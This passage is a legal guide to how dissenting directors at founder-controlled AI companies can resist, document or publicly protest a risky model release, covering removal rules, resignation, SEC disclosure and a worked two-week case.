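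Noble added that if the company proved disloyalty at trial, the judgment might support a later case under section 225(c). That September he found Michael disloyal, partly for leaking confidential information. A director who leaks a safety report could therefore lose their seat even if the founder's votes can't remove them. Any stockholder can bring the second case on the company's behalf, so the founder could bring it even if the board refused. In Michael's case, the 2015 order vacating the decision presumably removed the basis for such a suit.

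This route is too slow to remove a director before a release next month. Even with an expedited trial, Shocking Technologies needed more than eight months to get its first judgment. The good-faith condition may also prevent the removal of a sincere whistleblower. A director can be disloyal despite acting in good faith, so one who leaked a report to protect the company might lose the first case but keep the board seat in the second.

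### Nevada, Texas and the United Kingdom

| Law | Votes needed | Removal without a meeting | Director's right to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware | Majority of all votes | Yes, unless the charter forbids it | Only if the removal is for cause |
| Nevada | Two-thirds of all votes | Generally yes, with the same two-thirds | None in the removal statute |
| Texas | Majority, or more if the company's rules say so | Only if all stockholders sign, or the charter accepts fewer | None in the removal statute |
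| United Kingdom | Majority of votes cast | Not under the Companies Act | Yes, in writing and at the meeting |

Nevada's two-thirds threshold protects directors from some founders who could remove them with a simple majority in Delaware. Mark Zuckerberg's 60.6% of Meta's votes would be enough in Delaware but not in Nevada. If founder shares carry ten votes each, a founder needs just over 9% of the stock to remove directors in Delaware and about 17% in Nevada. At 100 votes a share, the difference is small, with about 1% needed in Delaware and 2% in Nevada.

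A founder can also try to move the company to another state. Morris James (2026) describes a challenge to a move from Delaware to Nevada at a company that Gregory Maffei controlled. Stockholders argued that the move would protect him and the directors from future lawsuits. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this protection was not the kind of special benefit that requires strict review. Removing a director in Nevada takes two-thirds of the votes, so a founder with between half and two-thirds would lose the power to do it alone. The founder might accept that in exchange for the protection from lawsuits.

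In the UK, removing a director under section 168 of the Companies Act 2006 requires a shareholder vote at a meeting, and whoever proposes the removal must normally give the company 28 days' notice. The director can speak at the meeting and have the company send shareholders a written statement of reasonable length, unless a court finds that the director is abusing the right. But a company's articles can add a faster method, such as letting a majority shareholder remove a director by written notice.

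### Getting around a director who stays

#### Waiting for the next election

If directors stand for election every year, the founder can support someone else at the next annual meeting. This attracts less attention than a removal and requires no explanation. A dissenter whose term ends in a few weeks has less time to get documents or win over colleagues than one elected last month.

#### Adding seats

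Under section 141(b), the bylaws normally set the number of directors, and a founder with a majority of the votes can usually amend the bylaws. Suppose investors elect three directors through their own class of stock and the founder elects the other two. The investors' directors can postpone a release by three votes to two. If the founder adds two seats and fills them with allies, the founder's side wins by four votes to three without removing anyone. If the charter fixes the number of seats, the founder would need a charter amendment, which the investors' three directors could block.

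#### Pressure to resign

A controller may pressure a director into resigning, without any vote. John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed Theranos, describes one case in *Bad Blood* (2018). Avie Tevanian, formerly Apple's head of software, joined the Theranos board in 2006. He noticed that product delays and revenue forecasts did not match what he had been told earlier, and asked to see the company's contracts with drug makers. In 2007 the chairman told him that Elizabeth Holmes, the founder, was unhappy with him and wanted him off the board. After a dispute over whether Tevanian could buy some of a departing co-founder's shares, a company lawyer accused him of bad faith and threatened legal action. Tevanian resigned, and warned the chairman in a letter that directors who did not fully go along with Holmes risked retribution.

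Holmes did not yet have the extra votes that later gave her control, but the pressure worked because an unpaid or modestly paid director has little reason to fight a company's lawyers to keep a board seat. A director under similar pressure should ask for any accusation in writing and show it to their own lawyer before replying.

Some companies ask new directors to sign a resignation in advance. Delaware law allows a resignation to take effect when a stated event happens, and specifically allows it to be irrevocable if the event is the director's failure to win enough votes for re-election. A director should not sign a resignation that takes effect whenever the founder asks.

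#### Founder veto agreements

A founder can also limit what the board may do. An agreement at the investment bank Moelis required the board to get founder Ken Moelis's approval before almost any important decision. Laster ruled in February 2024 that much of it was invalid because it took away the board's power to manage the company. The legislature responded that summer by adding section 122(18), which allows such agreements.

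An AI company might promise its founder that the board will not dismiss the chief executive, create a safety committee or postpone a product without the founder's consent. Unlike extra board votes, this promise only lets the founder block decisions. But if officers can release a model without a board vote, that power is enough to keep the board from stopping them.

A Section 122(18) agreement cannot include terms that would be unlawful in a charter, and directors still owe fiduciary duties when they approve one. A dissenting director can object to a new agreement, but an earlier board may have approved one before the dissenter joined. Because the agreement does not have to appear in the charter, a new director should ask for every contract between the company and its founder.

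### Whether a court would restrain the founder

A court can set aside a director's removal on equitable grounds even if the removal complies with section 141(k). No reported Delaware decision appears to involve a founder who removed a director for objecting to a dangerous product. The two most relevant cases concern a media merger and a struggling chain of appliance stores.

#### CBS and the controller's right to move first

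In 2018 Shari Redstone controlled about 79.6% of the votes at CBS through her family's company, National Amusements, which owned about 10.3% of CBS's stock by value. She wanted CBS to merge with Viacom, which her family also controlled. A special committee of five independent directors opposed the merger and feared she would replace them. They proposed issuing new voting shares to all stockholders, which would have cut National Amusements' share of the votes to about 17%.

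CBS and the committee asked the Court of Chancery to stop Redstone from changing the board or its rules before the directors met on May 17. An hour before the hearing on May 16, National Amusements announced that it had amended CBS's bylaws to require 90% of the directors to approve such a dividend at two meetings at least 20 business days apart. Redstone's side had three of the 14 directors, enough to block it.

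In *CBS Corporation, et al. v. National Amusements, Inc.* (Bouchard, 2018), the court refused to restrain the controller. Bouchard thought the directors had a plausible claim, partly because CBS had promised investors for years that an independent board would govern it. But the threatened harm was not irreparable, because the court could reverse an improper removal later. Precedent also supported a controller's right to act first to protect its control. Nobody had found a case where a court restrained a controller this way, and Bouchard thought it would take "a truly extraordinary set of circumstances".

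The parties settled (Kotler and McDonald, 2018, *Lessons from the CBS-NAI Dispute, Part IV*), so the court never decided whether the bylaw was valid or whether a board may dilute a controller who threatens to abuse its power.

An AI company's directors could use part of Bouchard's reasoning. If the company has told investors or the public that independent directors oversee safety, a founder who removes them to avoid that oversight may be breaking a similar promise. The harm could also be harder to undo, because a court that later reinstated the directors could not recall model weights published in the meantime. The directors would still be asking for an order that Bouchard had found no precedent for.

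#### Sears Hometown and the removal of two dissenters

Edward Lampert controlled a majority of the stock in Sears Hometown and Outlet Stores. In 2019 a committee of three independent directors planned to close the company's loss-making Hometown business and keep the profitable Outlet stores. Lampert thought the closure would provoke claims from hundreds of store operators and destroy the company's value. He offered to buy the whole company for $2.25 a share, and the committee asked for $9.50.

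On April 15, the committee's deadline for a deal, Lampert acted by written consent. He changed the bylaws so that the closure would need 90% of the board's votes at two meetings at least 30 business days apart. He also removed the two committee members who had argued with him most and replaced them with people suggested by a friend whose fund had financed one of his companies. The third member, Kevin Longino, considered suing but thought it might take a year or more. He stayed on as what he called a last "line of defense".

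In *In re Sears Hometown and Outlet Stores, Inc. Stockholder Litigation* (Laster, 2024), the court upheld both the bylaw and the removals. Laster held that controllers who use their votes to change the status quo owe a limited duty not to harm the company or its minority stockholders intentionally or through gross negligence. He also applied enhanced scrutiny, which required Lampert to show that he had a legitimate aim, reasonable grounds for thinking action necessary, and a reasonable method. Laster found no earlier decision that applied this test to a controller who removed directors.

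Lampert passed the court's review because he sincerely and reasonably feared the closure, had tried to negotiate first, and removed two directors instead of the whole board. But he then bought out the other stockholders, with Longino the only member left on the committee, at a price the court found unfair. The court initially set damages at $18.3 million. After it reduced them by about $10 million, Lampert and his affiliates settled for $9.37 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Eddie Lampert Settles Challenge to Sears Hometown Restructuring* (2025).

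*Sears* left at least two questions open. Dechert's *Delaware Court of Chancery Identifies Fiduciary Duties and Standard of Review* points out that Laster did not say which test applies when a controller acts on a "clear day", with no immediate threat. Young Conaway's *In re Sears Hometown and Outlet Stores, Inc. Stockholder Litigation* (2024) notes that he also did not say how serious an intervention must be to trigger enhanced scrutiny. The Delaware Supreme Court does not appear to have reviewed his test.

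In 2025, the Delaware legislature reduced controllers' liability by adding section 144(d)(5), which protects them from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the 2025 changes to section 144 are constitutional (Redburn, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Heightened Protection for Controlling Stockholder Transactions*). A court might still reverse a grossly negligent removal of a director, but the founder would not owe damages for it.

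#### Removal to silence a safety objection

Suppose a founder removes a director the day after she asks the board to delay a release. The director could argue that Lampert had to act because the committee was about to close a business without his consent, whereas a lone dissenter cannot stop anything. The founder's allies already have the votes, so the most likely purpose of removing her is to stop her questions. Laster also noted that Lampert had the most to lose as a stockholder, but a founder with 10% of the stock and most of the votes bears much less of the loss from a mistake.

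The founder would reply that section 141(k) allows removal without cause, so a court that required a good reason for every removal would be rewriting the statute. The founder may also sincerely believe that a divided board is hurting the company.

If the release is lawful and the founder has considered the test results, this argument will probably succeed.

The director's case is much stronger if the founder removed her to hide a test result from the other directors or to push through a release that the founder knew was illegal. Those facts would suggest that the founder intended to harm the company, or at least had an improper aim. Emails sent just before the removal may be the best evidence. If the director had asked the founder for the report in writing, her request would show that the founder knew what she was looking for.

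A removed director can ask the Court of Chancery under section 225 to rule that she still holds office, but winning may achieve little. Sidley's *Director Wins In Claim of Improper Removal* describes *Barbey v. Cerego*, in which the courts denied relief despite what the court called "unusual and troubling circumstances". By the time a director returns to the board, the company may have released the model, and the founder can try to remove her again with better-documented reasons.

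### Protecting a seat in advance

A director has the most leverage before joining the board, and an investor has the most during a funding round. The table lists the terms worth requesting.

| Term | What it prevents | How the protection can end |
|---|---|---|
| A class seat in the charter | Removal without cause by the founder's general votes | The class converts into common stock, or its holders turn against the director |
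| Staggered terms in the charter | Removal without cause during the term | The board and the founder amend the charter |
| A voting agreement that the founder signs | The founder voting to remove or replace the investor's director | The investor waives it, or it expires, often when the company goes public |
| An investor veto over board size and bylaw changes | New seats for allies, or bylaws that tie the board's hands | The investor consents |

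A class seat offers the most protection, and section 141(d) lets the charter give the director who holds it a term longer than a year. The class of stock need not belong to an investor. In 2023 Anthropic described a special class of stock that elects some of its directors and is held by a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. A founder cannot outvote the trust to remove such a director without cause, and the trust does not profit from an early release.

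English law also lets a company use weighted votes to protect a director from removal. In *Bushell v. Faith* (1970), the House of Lords upheld a rule in a company's articles that tripled the votes on a director's own shares for any proposal to remove that director. Such a rule helps only a director who owns a substantial number of shares.

An independent director who can get none of these terms should at least secure a written right to have the company pay legal costs as they arise. Under section 145(j), rights to indemnification and payment of expenses normally continue after a director leaves office, so the founder cannot end them by removing the director.

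## Resigning, with or without public reasons

A dissenting director can also resign before the founder acts. Resigning takes one email, and a director who gives reasons may alert investors to a danger the company has kept quiet. But the founder can then fill the seat, and the director loses the rights that let them see and question the test results. Resigning is therefore likely to affect a release only if the people who learn the reasons have some power over the founder.

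### How a resignation takes effect

Under section 141(b) of the Delaware Code, a director may resign at any time by notifying the company in writing or electronically. The director does not need the board to accept the resignation. Eckstein and Granov explain in *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations* that lawmakers did not want a board to leave a departing director's status in doubt by refusing to act.

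The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Biolase v. Oracle Partners* (2014) that a director can also resign orally, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Validity of Oral Resignation of Board Member*. A director who says "I quit" during an argument about a release may therefore lose the seat. In a 2020 opinion reproduced by Justia, the Court of Chancery had to decide whether a MondoBrain director had resigned through a remark to a fellow consultant at the company. He had taken more than a week to tell the board that he had not meant to resign. A director who is still undecided should avoid saying "quit" or "resign", and should correct any misunderstanding in writing the same day.

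A resignation takes effect on delivery unless it specifies a later date or a future event. A director who chooses a later date keeps the vote and the right to see records until then. Under section 223 of the DGCL, that director can usually vote on who fills the seat. The National Law Review notes that California likewise lets a company elect a successor before a delayed resignation takes effect. A minority director cannot choose the successor alone, but the delay gives a friendly investor time to find a candidate.

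A director could also make the resignation conditional, so that it takes effect if the company releases the model without repeating a failed test. This may pressure a founder who wants to keep the director, perhaps because investors trust her, but it would give a founder who wants her gone another reason to release the model without retesting.

An employee director should say whether they are resigning from the job, the board or both. Writing "I am leaving the company" could end both roles, even if the director meant to give up only one.

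### What the director gives up

Once the resignation takes effect, the director can no longer vote, take part in the board's deliberations or use section 220(d) to inspect records. A request that the company has not yet answered probably lapses, because the right belongs to sitting directors. A former director who owns stock can still demand records as a stockholder, but under the narrower rules Delaware adopted in 2025. The duty of confidentiality continues, so a director who read the red-team report while in office still cannot publish it.

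Resigning also removes an obstacle for the founder. While the dissenter sits on a five-person board, the other four directors need the dissenter's signature to act by written consent. After the resignation, those four can approve a release without a meeting by signing one document. Section 223 normally also lets them fill the empty seat, even if too few directors remain for a quorum.

If one class of stock elects the seat, any remaining directors elected by that class can normally fill the vacancy. If there are none, the class can vote. An investor that agrees with its departing director can therefore replace them with another skeptic, who would have a director's full rights and no history of conflict with the board. The investor should choose the successor before the director resigns, so that the seat is not empty when the board considers the release.

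Resigning ends a director's responsibility for the board's later decisions but does not cancel any liability for earlier ones. It also stops the company from using the director's name to reassure customers about safety.

### Noisy withdrawal by lawyers

In a noisy resignation, the director states the disagreement that caused it. The phrase comes from "noisy withdrawal", a practice that developed under lawyers' ethics rules. A lawyer must stop representing a client if the work would further a crime or fraud, but must also keep the client's secrets. If the lawyer leaves silently, the client may keep showing the lawyer's opinions to investors. The American Bar Association's 1983 model rules therefore let a lawyer announce the withdrawal and disown earlier documents without saying why. In 1992 the association's ethics committee applied the idea to a client who was using a lawyer's work in a continuing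 fraud.

In November 2002, after the collapse of Enron, the SEC proposed to make noisy withdrawal compulsory in some cases. The proposal covered outside lawyers who had reported a serious violation to a company's leaders and received no adequate response. If the violation was continuing or about to happen, and was likely to cause substantial financial harm, the lawyer would have had to:

- stop representing the company;
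- tell the SEC within one business day that the withdrawal was for professional reasons; and
- disown any SEC filing that the lawyer had helped prepare and believed to be misleading.

Many lawyers objected that clients would stop confiding in them. In January 2003 the SEC adopted a rule requiring lawyers to report violations inside the company, but left out the compulsory withdrawal. It proposed instead that the company disclose the lawyer's departure, but never adopted that either.

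A director's resignation is only loosely comparable to a lawyer's noisy withdrawal. The lawyer is disowning their own work, whereas the director belongs to the body that made the decision. Ethics rules specify when lawyers may disown a document, but no similar code covers directors. Those rules also connect noisy withdrawal with fraud, so its meaning is fairly clear. Outsiders learn much less from a resignation alone, because a director can leave for any reason.

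US securities law does have one close equivalent for directors. A company files a registration statement with the SEC before a public stock offering. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue the company's directors if the statement contains a material falsehood. A director can avoid this liability by resigning before the statement takes effect and telling the SEC and the company in writing that he or she has resigned and will not be responsible for the false part.

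Resigning with stated reasons could matter at AI companies that are about to sell stock to the public. Anthropic has filed for an offering, and *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing for one in July 2026. If a registration statement claims that the company never releases a model that has failed a safety test, and a director knows that it has done so, the director could resign and write to the SEC about that claim. The letter might delay the offering, but the company could still release the model.

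### What a public company must disclose

US public companies report important events to investors on Form 8-K. Item 5.02(a) applies when a director resigns, or refuses to stand for re-election, because of a disagreement with the company about its operations, policies or practices. An executive officer must also have known about the disagreement.

A dispute over a model release easily fits this description, since releasing products is part of the company's operations and its frontier safety framework is a policy. The company is more likely to deny that the dispute caused the resignation or that any executive knew about it. A director can prevent both arguments by writing to the chief executive, "I am resigning because the board approved this release before the safety team had repeated the failed test."

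The company then has to take several steps:

1. Within four business days of the notice, it files the report with a brief description of the disagreement. If the director gives notice on a Thursday, the report is due by the following Wednesday.
2. It attaches any letter the director has written to it about the circumstances of the resignation.
3. It gives the director a copy of its account no later than the day it files.
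4. It lets the director reply, and files the reply within two business days of receiving it.

Because the company must publish the letter, the director should leave out anything that would help someone defeat the model's safeguards.

Under SEC staff guidance (2017), the company's time to report a resignation starts when a director gives notice of a decision to resign, even if the notice is spoken, conditional or subject to the board's acceptance. Merely discussing a resignation does not start it. The guidance concerns the neighboring rule on ordinary departures, but the same approach should apply to a resignation over a disagreement.

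A director can make the dispute public without leaving immediately, for example by giving notice of a resignation that takes effect in a month. The company would have to report the notice within four business days, while the director could still vote and ask for documents. Refusing to stand for re-election works the same way and may leave the director in office for longer. In either case, the founder can respond by removing the director early.

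Under the guidance, a founder may also be able to avoid publicity by not renominating a director, because the company does not have to file a Form 8-K when it makes that decision. It does have to file one if the director, on hearing the news, resigns or says they will not stand for re-election. A dissenter whom the founder plans to drop can therefore still put the disagreement on the public record, but only by acting before the election.

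#### The Hewlett-Packard case

The best-known application of the rule is the SEC's *In the Matter of Hewlett-Packard Company* (2007). Hewlett-Packard had investigated leaks from its boardroom and identified the director responsible. Another director, the venture capitalist Thomas Perkins, chaired the nominating and governance committee. He believed that he and the board's chairman had agreed to deal with the leaker privately, but the chairman took the findings to the full board on May 18, 2006.

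The board deliberated for about 90 minutes. Perkins objected that it was handling the matter badly and that the leak was a fairly minor offense. The directors voted by secret ballot to ask the culprit to resign. Perkins objected again, resigned and walked out, and the culprit refused to go.

Hewlett-Packard reported Perkins' resignation on May 22 without mentioning a disagreement. On its lawyers' advice, it had concluded that his disagreement was with the chairman, not the company. The SEC rejected that distinction because the dispute concerned corporate governance and the company's policies on sensitive information. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive had attended the meeting, and its minutes recorded that Perkins had "restated his strong objections to the process".

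SEC staff later turned the decision into general guidance, which PwC reproduces. Under that guidance, a disagreement with the process chosen by a chairman and other directors can count as a disagreement about the company's policies or practices. A director who resigns because the founder kept a test report from the board could rely on this, even if the director had not yet decided whether the model was safe.

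The case is less encouraging about enforcement. Hewlett-Packard did not disclose more until September 6, three and a half months after its first filing, and only after Perkins and the SEC's staff had questioned that filing. In that time, an AI company could have released the model and begun work on the next one. The Associated Press' *Hewlett-Packard settles SEC claim over director's resignation tied to spying scandal* (2007) reports that the company paid no fine, admitted no guilt, and only had to agree not to break the reporting rules again.

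### Resigning from a private AI company

Private companies generally do not file Form 8-K, so if a director of a private AI developer resigns over a release, Item 5.02(a) does not require the company to tell its investors or the public why. The company can thank the director for their service and say nothing else. The director's resignation letter reaches only the people the director may lawfully send it to.

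A resigning director can share confidential reasons with the rest of the board, often with an investor who has a right to fill the seat, and with a regulator if the resignation letter reports a suspected violation. The director can give everyone else only an opinion that reveals no confidential facts.

Under the UK's Corporate Governance Code, which applies to certain listed companies, a non-executive director who resigns with unresolved concerns should give the chair a written statement for the board. This helps if the founder has withheld information from other directors. The Code does not require the company to show the statement to shareholders.

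A departing director should also be careful about signing anything. The company may offer to vest the director's stock options early in return for a promise not to criticize it. The director can turn down the offer and still resign, because Delaware law does not require any agreement.

Before joining a private company's board, a director could ask for a contract that copies Item 5.02(a). It might require the company to send a departing director's statement to every investor with a board seat within four business days, under a promise of confidentiality. A founder might accept this more readily than a veto over releases. If the director resigned early enough, the investors would hear the reasons in time to raise them with the founder before the release.

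### How often directors give public reasons

Public companies very rarely report that a director left over a disagreement. Eckstein and Granov collected 54,404 Form 8-K filings made between 2016 and 2024 by companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. In these filings, companies announced 3,825 resignations by directors and senior executives and attributed only four, or about 0.1%, to a disagreement over operations, policies or practices. In those four cases, the conflict had often become public before the filing.

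The 0.1% figure somewhat exaggerates how rare such disclosures are among directors, because the total includes executives, whose disagreements Item 5.02(a) does not cover. But even if directors accounted for only a quarter of the resignations, four disclosures would be about 0.4% of directors' resignations. The sample also omits companies that had failed or shrunk and left the index before the researchers collected the data, and serious disputes may be more common at those companies.

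The count alone cannot show whether directors seldom leave over disagreements or companies seldom admit it. Eckstein and Granov suspect that companies seldom admit it, and one of their examples comes from Meta, Facebook's parent and a founder-controlled AI developer. In February 2022, Meta announced that Peter Thiel, an early Facebook investor who had served on the board for many years, would not stand for re-election. Meta's filing cited no disagreement. News reports in 2023 described his frustration with the company's spending on the metaverse, a project to build virtual worlds, and said he had raised it at a board meeting before he left.

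The example suggests but does not prove that Meta broke the rule. Item 5.02(a) applies only if the disagreement caused the departure, at least in part, and press reports in 2022 said that Thiel wanted to spend more time supporting political candidates. When a director has several reasons for leaving, the company can more easily justify reporting none of them. A dissenter who wants the dispute disclosed should therefore name it as a cause in the resignation letter.

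Directors have their own reasons to stay quiet. Eckstein and Granov argue that other companies see directors who protest as troublemakers and avoid appointing them. In the Chinese study of recorded dissents, by contrast, dissenters gained board seats at other companies, but they had voted against a proposal and had not necessarily resigned. Directors may also avoid a public protest because they are friends with the remaining directors or own stock that would lose value if investors took the warning seriously.

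#### What silent departures reveal

A director who resigns without giving reasons may still signal trouble at the company. *The dark side of outside directors* (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, 2010) examined 30,421 departures by outside directors in a sample of 10,513 US companies between 1989 and 2004. Most companies made directors retire at around 70 or a little later, so the paper counted earlier departures as surprises. After a surprise departure, a company was almost 20% more likely to correct its published earnings and 35% more likely to face a class action for securities fraud.

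Losing a good director probably did not cause these problems, because the false accounts usually came before the departure. The researchers concluded that some directors leave when they expect bad news, to protect their reputations or avoid the extra work. They acknowledged that others may leave because they feel unable to stop bad decisions. Many minority directors at a founder-controlled company would feel the same way.

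Fahlenbrach and colleagues also summarize a study by Bar-Hava and Segal of 900 director departures between 2004 and 2007. The risk of litigation rose after directors left, whatever reason they gave, and Bar-Hava and Segal concluded that some were hiding their real reasons. An investor can therefore treat an early exit as a weak warning, but can't tell from the exit alone whether the problem is in the accounts or in a model's safeguards.

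### Whether a public protest changes the company

The most hopeful evidence comes from *Upheaval in the Boardroom* (Dewally and Peck, 2010), which compared 52 resignations that outside directors announced in the press between 1990 and 2003 with 52 quiet departures. In about half of the public cases, the director claimed to be too busy, and in the rest, the director criticized the company or its management. The critics were often finance professionals who had served on audit or pay committees. They tended to leave companies with falling sales, small boards and a chief executive who also chaired the board.

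In the six months after the resignations were announced, the companies replaced managers more often and their stocks beat the market. Dewally and Peck infer that public criticism pushed weak boards to act. But only about 26 of the resignations involved criticism, and they came from companies that were already in trouble and might have replaced their managers anyway.

Agrawal and Chen's study points in the opposite direction. It examined 181 resignations between 1994 and 2006 in which directors left amid a dispute and asked for their reasons to be made public. According to Fahlenbrach and colleagues, stock prices fell on the news, and the companies performed worse over the following year and were more likely to leave the stock exchange later. The two studies chose their cases and measured performance differently, so they do not directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that investors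 notice a public protest, but that it does not reliably improve the company.

A more recent case at Harley-Davidson shows that a protest may achieve little even at a company without a controlling founder. Lopez's *Cracks in the Boardroom* describes how Jared Dourdeville, who had represented the investor H Partners on the board for three years, resigned in April 2025. In a five-page letter, which the company filed with the SEC, he expressed "grave concerns" about its culture and accountability. The stock fell by about 11%. H Partners then campaigned to change the board and replace the chief executive, but stockholders re-elected every director.

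#### The 23andMe resignations

Independent directors at the genetic-testing company 23andMe opposed its co-founder and chief executive, Anne Wojcicki, who held about 49% of the votes. In July 2024 she offered to buy the shares she did not own for 40 cents each. A special committee of independent directors rejected the offer and asked for a better one.

On September 17, 2024, all seven independent directors resigned together, leaving Wojcicki as the only director, and published their letter to her. They wrote that she had not produced a fully financed proposal that served the other stockholders. They also disagreed with her about the company's direction, and said they were leaving "because of your concentrated voting power" to avoid a long and distracting dispute.

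The protest attracted wide attention but did not end Wojcicki's control. In October the company appointed three new independent directors. Nasdaq requires even controlled companies to have independent directors on their audit committees, so she could not have governed alone for long without losing the listing. In November the company cut about 40% of its staff.

In March 2025 the new directors rejected another offer from Wojcicki, the founder. It included 41 cents a share in cash, equal to about two cents a share before the company merged every 20 shares into one. The company filed for bankruptcy later that month, and Wojcicki resigned as chief executive but stayed on the board. In July 2025 a nonprofit she had founded bought most of the business for $305 million.

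Seven 23andMe directors resigned at once and published their reasons, but this did not persuade the founder to make an acceptable offer or give up her votes. The resignations cannot explain the company's bankruptcy, because it was already losing money and had suffered a serious data breach. One director leaving a private AI company would have less influence. The founder would not need replacements to satisfy a stock exchange, and the public might never see the resignation letter.

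The directors of 23andMe also gave up the power to dismiss Wojcicki as chief executive when they resigned. They outnumbered her seven to one on the board, although she might have responded to a dismissal by trying to replace them. Directors who have the votes to postpone a model release should use them before considering a joint resignation.

#### Departures from AI companies

No press report up to early October 2026 appears to describe a director resigning from a leading AI developer's board in protest over safety. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left OpenAI's board in November 2023 as part of the agreement that brought Sam Altman back. Ilya Sutskever left the board at the same time but stayed with the company until May 2024. Fortune (2024) reports that when he left the company, he said he was confident that OpenAI would build an AI that was "both safe and beneficial". Jan Leike, who had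 led a safety team with him, left within days and publicly warned that OpenAI was overdue to take the consequences of advanced AI seriously.

Other employees have been as outspoken as Leike. According to Mint, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, explained his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some of the researcher's colleagues publicly endorsed his view while staying at Anthropic.

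### Whether quitting can breach a director's duty

A director who believes a release is dangerous may worry that resigning would itself be disloyal. Two 2013 Delaware rulings give some basis for that worry, and Eckstein and Granov argue that the rulings discourage directors from resigning in protest.

The first ruling concerned Puda Coal, a Delaware company that operated in China. Stockholders alleged that its chairman had secretly transferred the company's main business to himself, and that the independent directors had failed to notice for well over a year. After the transfer came to light, independent directors resigned. Leo Strine, then head of the Court of Chancery, refused to dismiss the claims against them. "There are some circumstances in which running away does not immunize you," he said. He was troubled that directors who believed the chairman had stolen the business might have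 left him in charge without making the company sue.

A few weeks later, in *Rich v. Chong*, the same court considered Fuqi International, a jewelry company that also operated in China. Managers had sent about $120 million to outside parties without proper records. The company announced an investigation, but management failed to pay the investigators, and independent directors resigned. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock let a stockholder's suit go ahead. He cited *Puda Coal* and suggested that those directors might have breached their duties by resigning.

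Neither judge held a director liable for resigning. Both were deciding whether a lawsuit could continue, so they assumed the stockholders' allegations were true. Strine also ruled orally, which makes his decision a weaker precedent than a written opinion.

Both cases also differ from an ordinary safety dispute because the directors had reason to suspect that managers were taking the company's property and, as independent directors, could investigate or sue. A founder who lawfully releases a model after the board has read the test results is not taking the company's property. A minority director cannot make the company sue, and one who resigns usually leaves behind other directors who have seen the same evidence. Resigning in those circumstances is very unlikely to be a breach.

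The risk grows if the director is the only board member who knows that the founder falsified a test result, or if all the independent directors resign together and leave the company to someone they believe is breaking the law. *Gerdes v. Reynolds* (1941) supports this concern. The New York court held directors liable for leaving an investment company without proper protection when they sold control and resigned in favor of buyers who looted it.

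In *Francis v. United Jersey Bank*, the New Jersey court expected a director to resign if colleagues would not correct illegal conduct. To satisfy both this case and *Puda Coal*, a director can, before resigning, send the evidence to every other director, propose an investigation or a delay, and report a suspected violation to the authority that can deal with it. The resignation letter should then list what the director asked for and what the board has not yet done, so that the remaining directors cannot later claim nobody told them.

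## A worked case: two weeks before a release

This case uses an invented company, a private Delaware corporation based in San Francisco. It has enough revenue that California's SB 53 requires it to follow its published safety framework. Its founder is chief executive and chair, casts five of the nine votes on a five-person board, and holds 70% of the stockholder votes. Stockholders may act by written consent. The chair or any two directors can call a board meeting on 24 hours' notice.

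Under the framework, a model crosses the danger threshold for hacking if it succeeds in more than 20% of simulated break-ins to computer networks. The company has promised to have a second team repeat the test before releasing any model that crosses the threshold. On day 1, a director notices in a product report that the new model scored 26%. Officers plan to offer the model to developers at the end of day 14, and no company rule requires a board vote.

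### An independent director

Suppose first that the director is independent. The founder can then remove her in an afternoon by signing a consent.

#### Day 1: request the records

The director emails the general counsel to ask for the full test report, any later tests of the same model, and the papers from the company's weekly launch meetings. She says she wants to check whether the release will comply with the framework, and asks for any legal advice the company has received on that question. She asks for an answer by day 3. She then saves a dated copy of the framework and calls her own lawyer, and she doesn't have to tell the founder about the call.

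A Delaware ruling shows why she should name the launch meetings in her request for records. *Jose Mellado, D.M.D. v. ACPDO Parent Inc* (David, 2023) concerned a company that managed dental practices in Florida. Jose Mellado and his wife had founded the practices and sat on the company's board, but a private-equity firm's directors could outvote them. David, a magistrate of the Court of Chancery, rejected Mellado's requests for almost two years of the other directors' communications, but recommended that the company hand over the agendas, minutes and materials from monthly operations meetings that two of those directors attended.

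The founder can send the test report within an hour, or stall by having the general counsel review the request. ACPDO took seven days to answer Mellado, and one of its objections was that his lawyer had sent the demand, so the director should sign the email herself. She can also ask a friendly colleague to make the same request, so that a request still stands if the founder removes her.

ACPDO offered Mellado some of the records if he promised not to use them in any legal proceeding without its consent. If the founder proposes similar terms, the director can agree to keep the records confidential but should reject any ban on reporting to the authorities.

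#### Days 2 to 4: seek a meeting

The director needs one colleague to join her in calling a meeting. Otherwise, she has to ask the founder, who can refuse immediately. Noble found that Simon Michael's first request for a special meeting at Shocking Technologies failed. The board met on October 20, 2011, ten days after he sent a list of demands. A ten-day wait would use up most of the two weeks before this release.

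The founder could also call a meeting before she is ready. ACPDO gave Mellado two days' notice of a special meeting and sent the papers at 9:48 the night before. He asked for more time, but the board approved a share issue. Two directors voted for it and two against, but the bylaws gave the private-equity firm's two directors 60% of the votes. In the invented case, the founder could hold a vote on day 3, before the director has seen the test report. She should propose day 6 and, if he insists on an earlier date, ask the board to adjourn until the report arrives.

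#### Day 5: propose a specific test

In the report, the model succeeded in 13 of 50 break-in attempts. The founder can fairly reply that this may be chance, since a model with a true success rate of exactly 20% would succeed 13 or more times in about 19% of such tests. The director proposes that the second team repeat the test with 400 attempts. If the true rate is 26%, the larger test would give a result above the threshold more than 99% of the time.

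The team says the test will take six days. If it starts on day 6, it will finish on day 11, and the founder will have to postpone the launch only if the model fails. If the director waited until day 12 to propose the test, it would run until day 17 and the founder would have to delay the launch. Asking for the records on day 1 lets her make a proposal that is much easier to accept.

She should show it to the founder before the meeting, perhaps through a colleague he trusts. The other four directors have only four votes between them, so he is the one person she has to persuade. He can agree on the spot, refuse, or bring the release forward to day 7. If he won't wait for the test, she can suggest limiting access to vetted customers until the results are in.

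#### Day 6: vote and file the dissent

Suppose the founder refuses. He and two allies defeat the proposal by seven votes to two. That evening the director sends the secretary her dissent, with the test result, the threshold and the six-day estimate. The founder's allies can keep it out of the minutes, but she has already delivered it to the company. Her dissent will show that the second team could still have finished the test by day 12 when the board voted, though it will not delay the release.

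#### Days 7 to 9: consider a court and a regulator

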